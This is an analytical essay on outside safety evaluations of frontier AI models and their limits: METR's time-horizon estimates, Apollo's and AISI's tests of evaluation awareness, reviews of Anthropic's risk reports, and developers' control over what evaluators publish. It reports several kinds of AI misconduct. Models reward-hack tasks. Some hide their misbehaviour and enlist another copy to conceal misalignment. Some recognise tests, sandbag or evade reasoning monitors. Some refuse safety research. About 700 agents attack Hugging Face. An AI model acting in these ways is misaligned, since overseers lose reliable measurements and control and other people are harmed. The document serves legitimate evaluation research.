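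In the same way, 11.3 and 270 hours are rough lower and upper bounds on what GPT-5.6 Sol could have done honestly, without allowing for chance. The range is so wide partly because METR has few long tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative ones, so the interval around the 71-hour estimate extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR had warned since May that its suite's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, and it did not consider any of the three figures robust. The 20-hour bound it had used in November 2025 would not have helped, because the model falls below it under the standard treatment and far above it under the other two.

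METR also thought that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Different instructions might therefore have led to less cheating and a more usable measurement.

Cheating had mattered much less for earlier models. GPT-5.4, released in March, initially had an estimated horizon of about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, METR's human reviewers traced some of the model's successes to reward hacking, and removing them cut the estimate to about 6 hours. Counting cheating as success roughly doubled GPT-5.4's estimated horizon. It would have multiplied the estimate by 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and by more than 23 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

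These factors show how much each estimate depends on the scoring rule. They don't show how often each model cheated, since a few disputed runs on the longest tasks can change an estimate a lot. Someone who disagreed with METR's rule would still have had a usable figure for GPT-5.4, within a factor of about two. A single headline number was defensible for that model, as long as METR disclosed the correction, but would not have been for GPT-5.6 Sol.

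### A conclusion that rests on other evidence

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was "not significantly beyond the state-of-the-art" in software and research tasks, citing other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It therefore did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research and development (R&D), or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

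An evaluator can legitimately reach a conclusion after a measurement fails if the other evidence is strong enough and readers know what it is. METR's argument depends on an unstated premise, that the best models of the time could not fully automate AI research either. Earlier that month, METR had assessed one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and found it "likely unable" to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol does not include the word "likely".

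The benchmark scores came from OpenAI, and METR did not name the benchmarks. If the model had cheated on them too, its scores would have been inflated, which would make an unremarkable result more reassuring. The result would be less reassuring if the model had underperformed on purpose.

The trend is weaker evidence about a particular model than a working test would be. Past models have mostly landed near the trend, so the next one probably will too, but the trend can't show whether this model is an exception. METR's time-horizon test could have shown that if it had worked. Kaur's formula leaves the odds of danger unchanged when a result is equally likely from a dangerous model and an acceptable one. A reader who was 95% confident in the conclusion before the test should therefore have been about 95% confident afterwards.

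Later evidence also made the trend look less dependable. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected the acceleration it found at Anthropic in the autumn. He adds that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos, but the acceleration becomes clear once the data include unreleased models. An evaluator who extrapolates from public models may therefore be using an outdated rate, though this does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol was above the trend.

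METR's conclusion therefore supports the modest claim that the available evidence showed no sign of a large jump in ability. It is not independent test evidence that the model was below OpenAI's threshold.

METR also drew reassurance from the cheating. OpenAI had told it about incidents in which the model misbehaved and concealed what it had done. METR took the company's ability to catch and report these as a sign that it would also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. But a monitor that catches only clumsy misbehaviour would produce much the same record. METR acknowledged part of this problem, saying it could become more worried if future models misbehaved less, because they might have learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR thought ordinary testing before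 release could not rule out that a model had learned to evade detection, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Models beyond the range of the tests

A test can also fail to give an upper bound on a model's capabilities because the model does too well on it. To get a quick upper bound for Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR reported that it was "not able to upper-bound" the model's capabilities with these tasks. It added that the results were "consistent with" a roughly on-trend advance. That claim is true but weak, because without an upper bound the results are also consistent with an advance well above the trend.

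METR had better evidence for doubting that Mythos 5 could automate research. The model occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. A long project needs these skills, but a handful of errors does not show how often such errors would cause one to fail. METR said that a more confident assessment would take more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

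By September, METR was relying more on the developer. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) based its assessment primarily on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff, and background information about trends and earlier models. METR supplemented these sources with a few tests of its own.

Three weeks later, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with ten business days of access. It asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR said the work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any of Anthropic's thresholds and did not assess the model's alignment. This position was narrower than the one it took on GPT-5.6 Sol, when it gave an opinion on OpenAI's threshold after its main test had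 failed.

Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 was far from replacing its researchers, and that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. It added that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". A hurried reader could mistake this for confirmation from METR, but METR had not offered any. Six weeks later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI. Both statements can be true, because AI may have caused most of the doubling but not all of it.

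METR (2026) put its doubt first when it wrote of Claude Mythos 5.2, "We are uncertain, but think it's unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI R&D. This wording is harder to misread than a firm conclusion with caveats several paragraphs away. More information from a developer does not necessarily remove the doubt. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR wrote that much of the confidential evidence it saw had multiple plausible interpretations.

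The other remedy is to build harder tests. When METR (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's 20 November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

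Tasks like these can again give evidence of a ceiling, because a fully automated laboratory would have to design useful experiments. But METR's staff had to judge the designs themselves, so the result depends more on opinion than a computer-checked result would.

### When a model recognises the test

Anthropic gave Apollo Research, which tests models for misalignment, two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, one on 24 January 2026 and the other on 26 January. In a summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, Apollo reported that preliminary testing had found no "egregious misalignment", but that the model had shown "high levels of verbalized evaluation awareness", meaning it often said that it might be in a test.

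Apollo did not believe it could learn much more "without substantial further experiments", which it expected to take significant time. It "decided to not provide any formal assessment", much as an accountant can disclaim an opinion on a company's accounts. It also said that its work "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

A hypothetical example shows why Apollo was right to discount its own clean result. Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in 80% of the tests it does not recognise and in none of those it does, while an aligned model never misbehaves. If the misaligned model recognises 10% of tests, it misbehaves in 72% of all tests, and a clean result from one test multiplies the odds of misalignment by 0.28. If it recognises 90% of tests, it misbehaves in only 8%, and a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.92. An evaluator would write "no misalignment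 found" in both cases, but in the second the result is almost no evidence that the model is aligned.

AISI had access to an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days and published its results. It found no instances of the model sabotaging safety research "on our task suite", and it measured awareness directly.

| Measure of awareness | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated | 2.3% | 11.0% | 11.4% |
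| Picks out the test from a pair of conversations | 80% | 72% | 62% |
| Recognises a single conversation as a test | 45.5% | 12.5% | 15% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned evaluation least often but was the best at identifying evaluations when AISI asked it to, a task on which guessing would score 50%. An evaluator who counted only the model's remarks would have concluded that its awareness had fallen. AISI warned that the model might sabotage research only very rarely, or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it. AISI's finding about its own task suite is accurate even if the model recognised every task as a test, but extending the finding to the model's behaviour inside Anthropic requires assuming that this recognition made no difference.

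According to OpenAI, Apollo did report a result for GPT-5.5. Apollo gave the model a reason to sandbag by creating a situation in which the model understood that high scores might block its release or lead its developers to remove the skill. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. However, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with none in the counterfactual versions.

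The correct answers show that GPT-5.5 had the knowledge, whether or not it recognised the test. They are weaker evidence that it would not hold back when it believed the stakes were real, because a model that recognised a sandbagging test could answer correctly to look honest. GPT-5.5 also answered correctly in the other 48% of samples, which are more informative because they count against sandbagging if it suspected nothing there. That condition is uncertain, since AISI's figures for Opus 4.6 show that a model can recognise tests without mentioning them.

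### Underperformance that monitors miss

Reading what a model writes is the most direct way to look for sandbagging. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another Claude model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, and a researcher reviewed the suspicious ones. They found no explicit sandbagging, but Anthropic admitted that "sufficiently subtle unverbalized sandbagging could easily go undetected" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*).

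He thinks a better defence is to compare results that should rise and fall together. Opus 4.6 had improved on harmless biology tests, and he was suspicious that its scores on the dangerous ones had not risen in step. There may be an innocent explanation, but evaluators can use a gap like this to decide where to look, even if the model has written nothing incriminating.

AISI made a comparison of this kind, according to Anthropic's system card. It gave Opus 4.6 the same research tasks with either a safety objective or a general one, and the model refused more often when the objective was safety. Opus 4.6 refused safety research in 26% of interactions, down from 60% for Opus 4.5. Refusals do limited damage to a measurement because testers can see them and report them separately.

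A model that quietly does worse work is harder to spot, but the same comparison could expose it. For example, a model might solve 30% of coding tasks that testers describe as ordinary research, but only 20% of matched tasks that they describe as safety research. A tester who ran only the safety version would report 20% as the model's ability. With enough tasks to rule out chance, the gap would show that the model could do better than 20%. It would not prove sandbagging, since the model might have done worse for another reason.

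Monitors that read a model's reasoning may also become less reliable. Earlier Claude models given a harmful side task tended to fail when they could reason at length, because they mentioned the task in their reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, Opus 4.6 was much better at not mentioning it. A clean report from such a monitor is therefore weaker evidence for Opus 4.6 than for earlier models.

### Is awareness a flaw in the model or in the test?

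Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, said in response to the Opus 4.6 result that it was becoming harder to tell a model that is "genuinely aligned" from one "merely responding to the test". The writer Dylan Matthews called this very bad. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind disagreed, and thought a more likely explanation was that test set-ups share language and components that a model can easily recognise. A commentator known as janus welcomed the difficulty because it penalises shallow and deceptive testing. Mowshowitz, who collected these exchanges, agreed with Krier that the problem was predictable but still thought it was very bad.

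Krier and Hobbhahn could both be right, because Krier was explaining why models recognise tests and Hobbhahn was asking what the results mean once they do. If models recognise tests because the design is artificial, evaluators can change the design, but results from tests that a model has already recognised remain hard to interpret.

The tests of Opus 4.6 give Krier some support. Apollo saw many remarks about evaluation, while AISI saw them in only 2.3% of interactions. The two used different scenarios and possibly different versions of the model, but the contrast suggests that evaluation awareness depends partly on the test. But Opus 4.6 could tell AISI's simulations from real conversations 80% of the time, so more realistic tests may not be enough.

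To measure how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour, Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns in Opus 4.6 that represent being in a test, then repeated some of its evaluations. Certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and the other evaluations changed little. This suggests that awareness had made the original results somewhat too favourable but not meaningless. The true effect may be larger, because the intervention mainly reduced the model's statements about being tested and had much less effect on recognition it left unstated. The effect may also be smaller in practice. Anthropic suggested that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

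### What to publish after a test fails

An evaluator can withhold the result. METR publishes a time horizon once it has an estimate it "can stand behind", and it has listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without one. But METR also skips models because it has limited capacity, so readers can't tell from a missing estimate whether a measurement failed. If the strongest models are the most likely to make the test fail, the published trend will also tend to leave them out. Giving the reason for each missing estimate would let readers know which measurements failed and see where the trend omits models for that reason.

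When a few defensible choices lead to very different results, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol, it works better to publish the result under each choice. People may then quote whichever figure suits them. eWeek (2026) avoided this in its news story on the evaluation by reporting both 11.3 hours and more than 270 hours, and explaining that the difference came from how cheating was scored.

If the evaluator draws a conclusion from other evidence, readers need to know what that evidence is, who supplied it and whether the failed test contributed to the conclusion. METR disclosed that OpenAI had supplied the benchmark scores for GPT-5.6 Sol. But METR did not name the benchmarks, so readers could not judge whether the benchmarks were hard enough to reveal a jump in ability.

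An evaluator is right to decline to conclude when the remaining evidence could not change a reasonable person's mind. But doing so puts little pressure on the developer. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February without a formal assessment from Apollo, and a company that can release a model anyway has little reason to give testers more time. Mowshowitz worried that Anthropic might be interested only in outside testing that can be finished in three days. By publishing its refusal to conclude, Apollo at least made it harder for anyone to present its clean preliminary results as a pass.

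## What can an outside reviewer say about a developer's own safety argument?

Even when test results are mostly inconclusive, an outside reviewer can examine the argument a developer builds on them. The developer explains why it thinks a model's risk is low in a document sometimes called a safety case. The reviewer runs few or no tests and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR published five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, all of Anthropic's risk reports.

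An outside reviewer can judge three things separately: whether the conclusion is true, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether the evidence presented is sufficient. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, by a bad method. A builder who hits rock in one test hole and concludes that the whole site is solid may be right, but has too little evidence.

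METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades each major claim on three criteria that nearly match these verdicts. "Analytical rigor" covers the reasoning. "Agreement with claim" records whether METR thinks the claim has strong support, which can come from outside the developer's report. "Adequacy of information" covers only whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly and whether a little more information would easily clear up doubts, so a report can do well on it and still have too little evidence for its conclusion.

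METR calls a flaw "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. If METR already believes the conclusion for other reasons, even a very poor argument for it will contain no critical flaw.

### Opus 4 and 4.1: agreement with a warning

The first report concerned sabotage, meaning actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged this risk very low but not fully negligible for Anthropic's models of summer 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They considered nine routes to harm, such as poisoning the training data of later models, and relied on three general claims:

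- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

METR agreed with the first claim and mostly agreed with the other two. Anthropic had argued that the model could not carry out a complicated deception without writing out its plans, which monitors would probably notice. METR's main objection was that simpler behaviours, such as recognising a test or keeping quiet about a goal, might need no written reasoning, because training could turn them into habits. A model with such habits could behave well in every alignment test and leave nothing suspicious for a monitor to read. METR warned that Anthropic might be overconfident about the model's tendencies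 and the reliability of monitoring. It still thought this kind of hidden misalignment was unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4.

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, as it had done with OpenAI. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down misaligned thoughts, since a penalty could teach it to hide them. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who had only read the draft could not have discovered this. METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It interviewed only one before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

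METR agreed in its summary that the risk was "low", but further on it agreed that the risk was "very low". The difference hardly mattered in 2025, but by August 2026 Anthropic was using the two phrases as separate ratings in its reports.

### Opus 4.6: agreement on weaker support

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It found the evidence generally clear but thought several supporting claims were "weak without more analysis and experimentation".

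This time METR's main doubt was whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough to detect misalignment. The model might have recognised the tests, and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew about, so they might have missed other cases too. METR also drew on its own evidence. It disclosed that it had measured the model's time horizon, though not for the review, and that it had preliminary results from several unreleased evaluations.

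METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". Its agreement therefore depended partly on events after the decision that Anthropic's report was meant to justify.

### The May 2026 review: right conclusion, inadequate support

Two months later, METR reviewed a different argument about the same model. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6, and any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR graded five of the main claims, and the argument about risk depends on four of them.

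| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | METR's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of such a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model is very low | Significant issues | Agree |
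| The same would hold across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agree |

METR accepted the premise in the first row and the conclusion in the third, but was not sure that the premise was enough to establish low risk. Danger may not require full automation. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early proxy for other sciences, assuming that a model able to automate dangerous work elsewhere would automate AI research first. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument for it.

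The premise rested mainly on a survey of sixteen Anthropic employees, because the model had saturated most of the automated tests. The key survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. METR found faults in the survey's questions, its follow-up and the published summary.

The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The survey would have given the same result whether every respondent put the chance at 40% or at one in a thousand, so even honest answers could not support the claim that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting respondents enter any percentage.

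METR also doubted that the answers were well calibrated, meaning that things people call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Its trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's reports of how AI affects their own work. It was especially sceptical when employees who had barely used a model guessed at the best performance anyone could get from it.

The survey's wording may have nudged staff towards reassuring answers. The survey opened with a statement that it was a main input for ruling in or out ASL-4, a stricter level in Anthropic's safety policy. The table with the key question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered both the wording and the small number of respondents minor issues.

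Five of the sixteen had initially chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, and reported that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Even without pressure, following up on only the worrying answers biases the result, because any employee who had misread the question and answered "unlikely" was not asked to reconsider.

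One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic's report stated that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. During the review, Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". By METR's account, fifteen of the sixteen participants had put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups, and one had not answered. Anthropic had counted missing data as evidence of safety in the survey on which its argument mainly relied, and METR's original review classed this as a significant issue.

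METR agreed with the report's claim that the risk was very low, but concluded that the report did not adequately support it. On the report's evidence alone, METR "would likely disagree" with the claim. It agreed because of two pieces of evidence from outside the report. METR's own evaluations suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields, and after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model substantially automating any science relevant to the risk. Private information from Anthropic, such as examples of the model's mistakes, also helped, but METR still needed the outside evidence.

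METR's agreement covered automated research "in any domain", but METR said it lacked the expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity to investigate Anthropic's proxy assumption deeply. It also had not reviewed the risk report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. Its agreement about those fields seems to rest largely on the absence of public reports, which is weaker support than it had for AI research.

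### The reviews of the August 2026 report

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers Anthropic's next report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who read only the document can test whether its argument is coherent, but they cannot uncover a factual error like the one about training pressure in 2025.

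A reader can compare the claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) with one another without further access. One of the report's eight main claims is that severe misalignment which is both unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four more mildly worded claims, each based on different evidence: experience with earlier models ("unlikely"), experience with adversarially designed training ("somewhat unlikely"), the training of the models in question ("somewhat unlikely") and the alignment assessment ("unlikely").

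Four moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts at even odds and that each piece alone would lower the probability of misalignment to 30%, which multiplies the odds by 3/7. If all four are independent, the odds fall to (3/7)⁴, and the probability to about 3%. If all four depend on the same fact, for instance that nobody has caught a model in serious deception, the probability stays at 30%. A reviewer should therefore examine how the claims overlap as well as whether each one is reasonable. In 2025 METR complained that Anthropic did not make clear which evidence its conclusions most depended on.

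Anthropic said in the limitations of its August assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. METR had raised much the same concern in its reviews of October 2025 and March 2026.

METR had far more information for its November review, which covered automated research. It read a private version of the Risk Report and received extensive unpublished data as part of a wider investigation. METR found that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, and that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger.

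Access to the private version of Anthropic's August report made a difference. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version credited AI with a significant speedup of the company's research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

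The public wording accurately described the central estimate. But "not yet" meant that the line had not been crossed, and the estimate was too uncertain to show that. METR's own estimate for October ran from about 1.3 to 3, so the gap of 0.03 was much smaller than the uncertainty.

The factor of two mattered because of Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI automation as a plausible cause. In a securities filing that week, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra gave her own view that Anthropic had already met it. She took no part in METR's investigation and did not see the unredacted report.

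METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026, but its reservations changed. In 2025 it found the evidence in the report rigorous enough to support the conclusion. By May 2026 it needed outside evidence to reach the same conclusion. In November it disagreed with Anthropic about whether the models had crossed a threshold. Crossing it could affect what Anthropic's policy required, even if the immediate risk was low.

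The apparent move from "very low" in May to "low" in November is harder to interpret. METR's May review gives "very low" as Anthropic's conclusion, but also quotes Anthropic calling the risks "low for the time being". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, by a security blogger, describes the rating for automated research as unchanged at "low" but held with "noticeably less conviction". A reader who compared only METR's two headline sentences would see an increase in risk that may be partly a change of wording.

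### How much does a quiet release prove?

Kaur's formula for failed tests also applies to weeks or months of public use without an incident. Suppose an acceptable model never causes a noticeable incident, and a dangerous one has probability q of causing one during the period. A period without such an incident then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 1 − q.

If a model could do the work of a human researcher, many customers would want to use it that way, and some would probably say so publicly. Suppose there were a 90% chance of seeing such reports if the model had this ability. After a quiet period, a reader who began at even odds would put the chance that the model has it at about 9%. Sabotage is harder to notice, because a sabotaging model might wait for a better opportunity or hide what it had done. If the chance of noticing sabotage were only 10%, the same reader would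 still put its probability at about 47%. The 90% and 10% figures are invented, but the contrast suggests that the deployment record gave METR better support in May, when the question was whether the model could automate research, than in March, when it was whether the model might commit sabotage. The record still helped in March, because a lack of impressive new abilities also makes complicated sabotage less likely.

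A model's many public users try far more prompts, tools and tasks than any evaluator could in a laboratory. This partly addresses METR's worry that employees could not guess how well a new model might perform with better elicitation.

But nobody has this evidence when a company decides whether to release a model. According to METR, the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate for its claim about automated research, and the model's later record doesn't change how well informed the release decision was. A release can be risky even if no harm follows. A company can get some evidence earlier by releasing a model to a small group first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, but a small group will discover less than a wider one.

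A model that a company uses only internally has no public record either. METR's *Updates* summarizes its January 2025 argument that testing before public release is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk, because models can be dangerous before they are released. A reviewer who relies on evidence from public use can therefore say the least about unreleased models, which may be the most capable.

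### Reviewing the draft and its correction

METR's 2025 review covered only the last draft of Anthropic's report. METR disclosed in a footnote that an earlier version of its review had listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, compared with 3 and 9 in the published version. Anthropic had fixed many of them, and some of the remaining issues were new. The public got a better report but learned less about how well Anthropic reasons without outside help. That matters if the company makes its decisions before a reviewer has corrected the argument, or if nobody reviews its next report.

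In 2026 METR began publishing two reviews together, one of a developer's original text and one of a revised version. For the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it reviewed the 11 February draft and a corrected draft of 3 March. For the section on automated research, it reviewed the original and a version with changes it expected Anthropic to make. Both times it advised readers to use the review of the original.

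The two May reviews differ most on the missing survey answer. In the original, METR reported a significant issue with how Anthropic presented the evidence. In the update, it reported no presentation issues, because it expected Anthropic to correct the count. It also dropped a minor complaint that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing improvements to the model's scaffold.

Publishing both versions of the review rewards the company for correcting mistakes while keeping a record of them. But the updated review covered a text that Anthropic had not yet published, and METR could do no more than promise another review if the final version differed in ways that affected its opinion. Someone could also quote only the updated review to make the company look better.

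### The sentence people quote

Most readers of a long review will remember whether the reviewer agreed. On the web page for the 2025 report, Bowman and colleagues open with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, then mention an independent review by METR. That opening paragraph is accurate but omits the warning of overconfidence. Similarly, a company could answer questions about the May 2026 review by saying that METR agreed the risk was very low, even though METR thought the company had failed to show it. One could argue that a reviewer asked to judge an argument should judge only the argument and not share its own view of the risk.

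That would mislead readers in the other direction. If METR had written only that Anthropic's report was inadequate, many people would have inferred that METR thought the model was dangerous, and some might have acted on that belief. METR had evidence that the risk was very low, and officials deciding how worried to be about Opus 4.6 needed to know that. People who quote a review don't always choose the parts that favour the developer, either. After METR's November publications, Mowshowitz, Brinsa and Cotra all focused on the acceleration at Anthropic rather than on METR's agreement that the risk had been low.

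The better remedy is to make the agreement hard to quote without the criticism. In March, METR put its agreement in one sentence and its reservations in the next two, so the agreement could easily be quoted alone. In May, it put both in one sentence, first agreeing and then calling the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this". It also said what it would probably have concluded from the report alone, which is the more useful verdict for anyone judging Anthropic's decision to release the model.

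## Who decides what the published report says?

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text of METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR published it in June 2026. METR disclosed this in a note on independence. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had shared sensitive material for the evaluation.

METR added that it had changed none of its conclusions, takeaways or tone in response to the review. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that reviewers would check for trade secrets and other confidential details rather than approve conclusions about risk. METR was also free to publish anything based only on information that was by then public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight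 or accountability".

OpenAI's right to block publication covered much of what mattered in the evaluation. METR relied partly on information from OpenAI for its conclusions about both the model's abilities and misalignment, so the company could probably have stopped METR from publishing either conclusion while that information was secret.

Readers see an assurance that the company changed no conclusions only if the evaluation is published. Suppose evaluators complete ten evaluations, five reassuring and five alarming, and companies block four of the alarming ones. The public would see six reports, five of them reassuring, and all six could truthfully state that the company had changed no conclusions.

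### What OpenAI's contracts allow

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. One agreement allows a tester to use its results for research and academic publication if the use is not commercial, reveals no confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date.

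Another excerpt exempts non-commercial research on the public version of a model from confidentiality, so an outside group can test a released model and publish its findings. But by then the company has already decided to release the model, and the group has no access to internal information or to versions without safeguards.

OpenAI describes its review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. The contract excerpt that requires written approval doesn't limit refusals to those grounds, so a tester has to trust the company not to refuse for other reasons. The excerpts are illustrative, and individual contracts may be stricter or looser.

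One excerpt also makes the terms of the agreement confidential. A tester bound by that clause would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers who had final control over a report's content. OpenAI has sometimes given permission, and it disclosed some of the terms itself by publishing the excerpts.

### Silent exits and missing details

METR negotiated different terms for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered rogue deployments at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, whose text didn't need their approval. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits to improve accuracy or add information they supplied.

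Each company could also withdraw silently at any point before it approved non-public information for the report, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Each could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

METR's own choices also affected the text. It acknowledged that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions partly because it depends on good working relationships with companies. It left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

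An evaluator is right to leave out a claim it can't defend. It is harder to justify omitting a marginal claim to avoid conflict, because readers may want to judge its relevance for themselves. Because the report makes no comparisons, readers also can't infer from it that the four companies were equally careful.

### What a redaction statement does and does not reveal

METR opens many of its reports with a redaction summary statement, a short notice about whether the company removed information that mattered to the conclusions. In May, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Readers could learn from this that METR had seen the missing material and did not think its absence made the conclusions misleading.

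METR admitted that the companies had removed, without any note in the text, several interesting details that supported its key claims. Readers could not tell how much was missing or whether another expert would have thought it important. Outsiders need such details to check the claims, even if they make no difference to evaluators who have already seen them. A redaction statement also can't cover evidence that a company never showed the evaluator.

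A report is more useful when readers have a list of what was left out. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, said in an online comment that METR had redacted three things: further details and specific language about the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions. METR's argument depended on OpenAI's assurances, and readers at least learned from the comment that they were missing some of the wording behind those assurances.

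In August 2026, METR published an investigation of an attack by about 700 OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI defined the dates in scope. The investigators had seven specific questions to answer. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's plans for fixing the problem. The findings therefore don't establish whether OpenAI responded well.

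OpenAI also limited how much of the agents' reasoning METR could quote. METR's private report had more than 100 verbatim extracts, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases, so readers could tell the agents' own words from METR's interpretation.

| METR publication, 2026 | What the company could do | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
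| Frontier Risk Report, May (METR) | Leave silently before approving disclosures, and redact non-public information about itself | No redactions important to the conclusions beyond those noted |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June (METR) | Withhold approval of the text, and block conclusions based on non-public information | No changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone |
| Hugging Face incident, August (METR) | Set the scope, and redact any non-public information | No important redactions beyond those noted, but edits to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's feedback |
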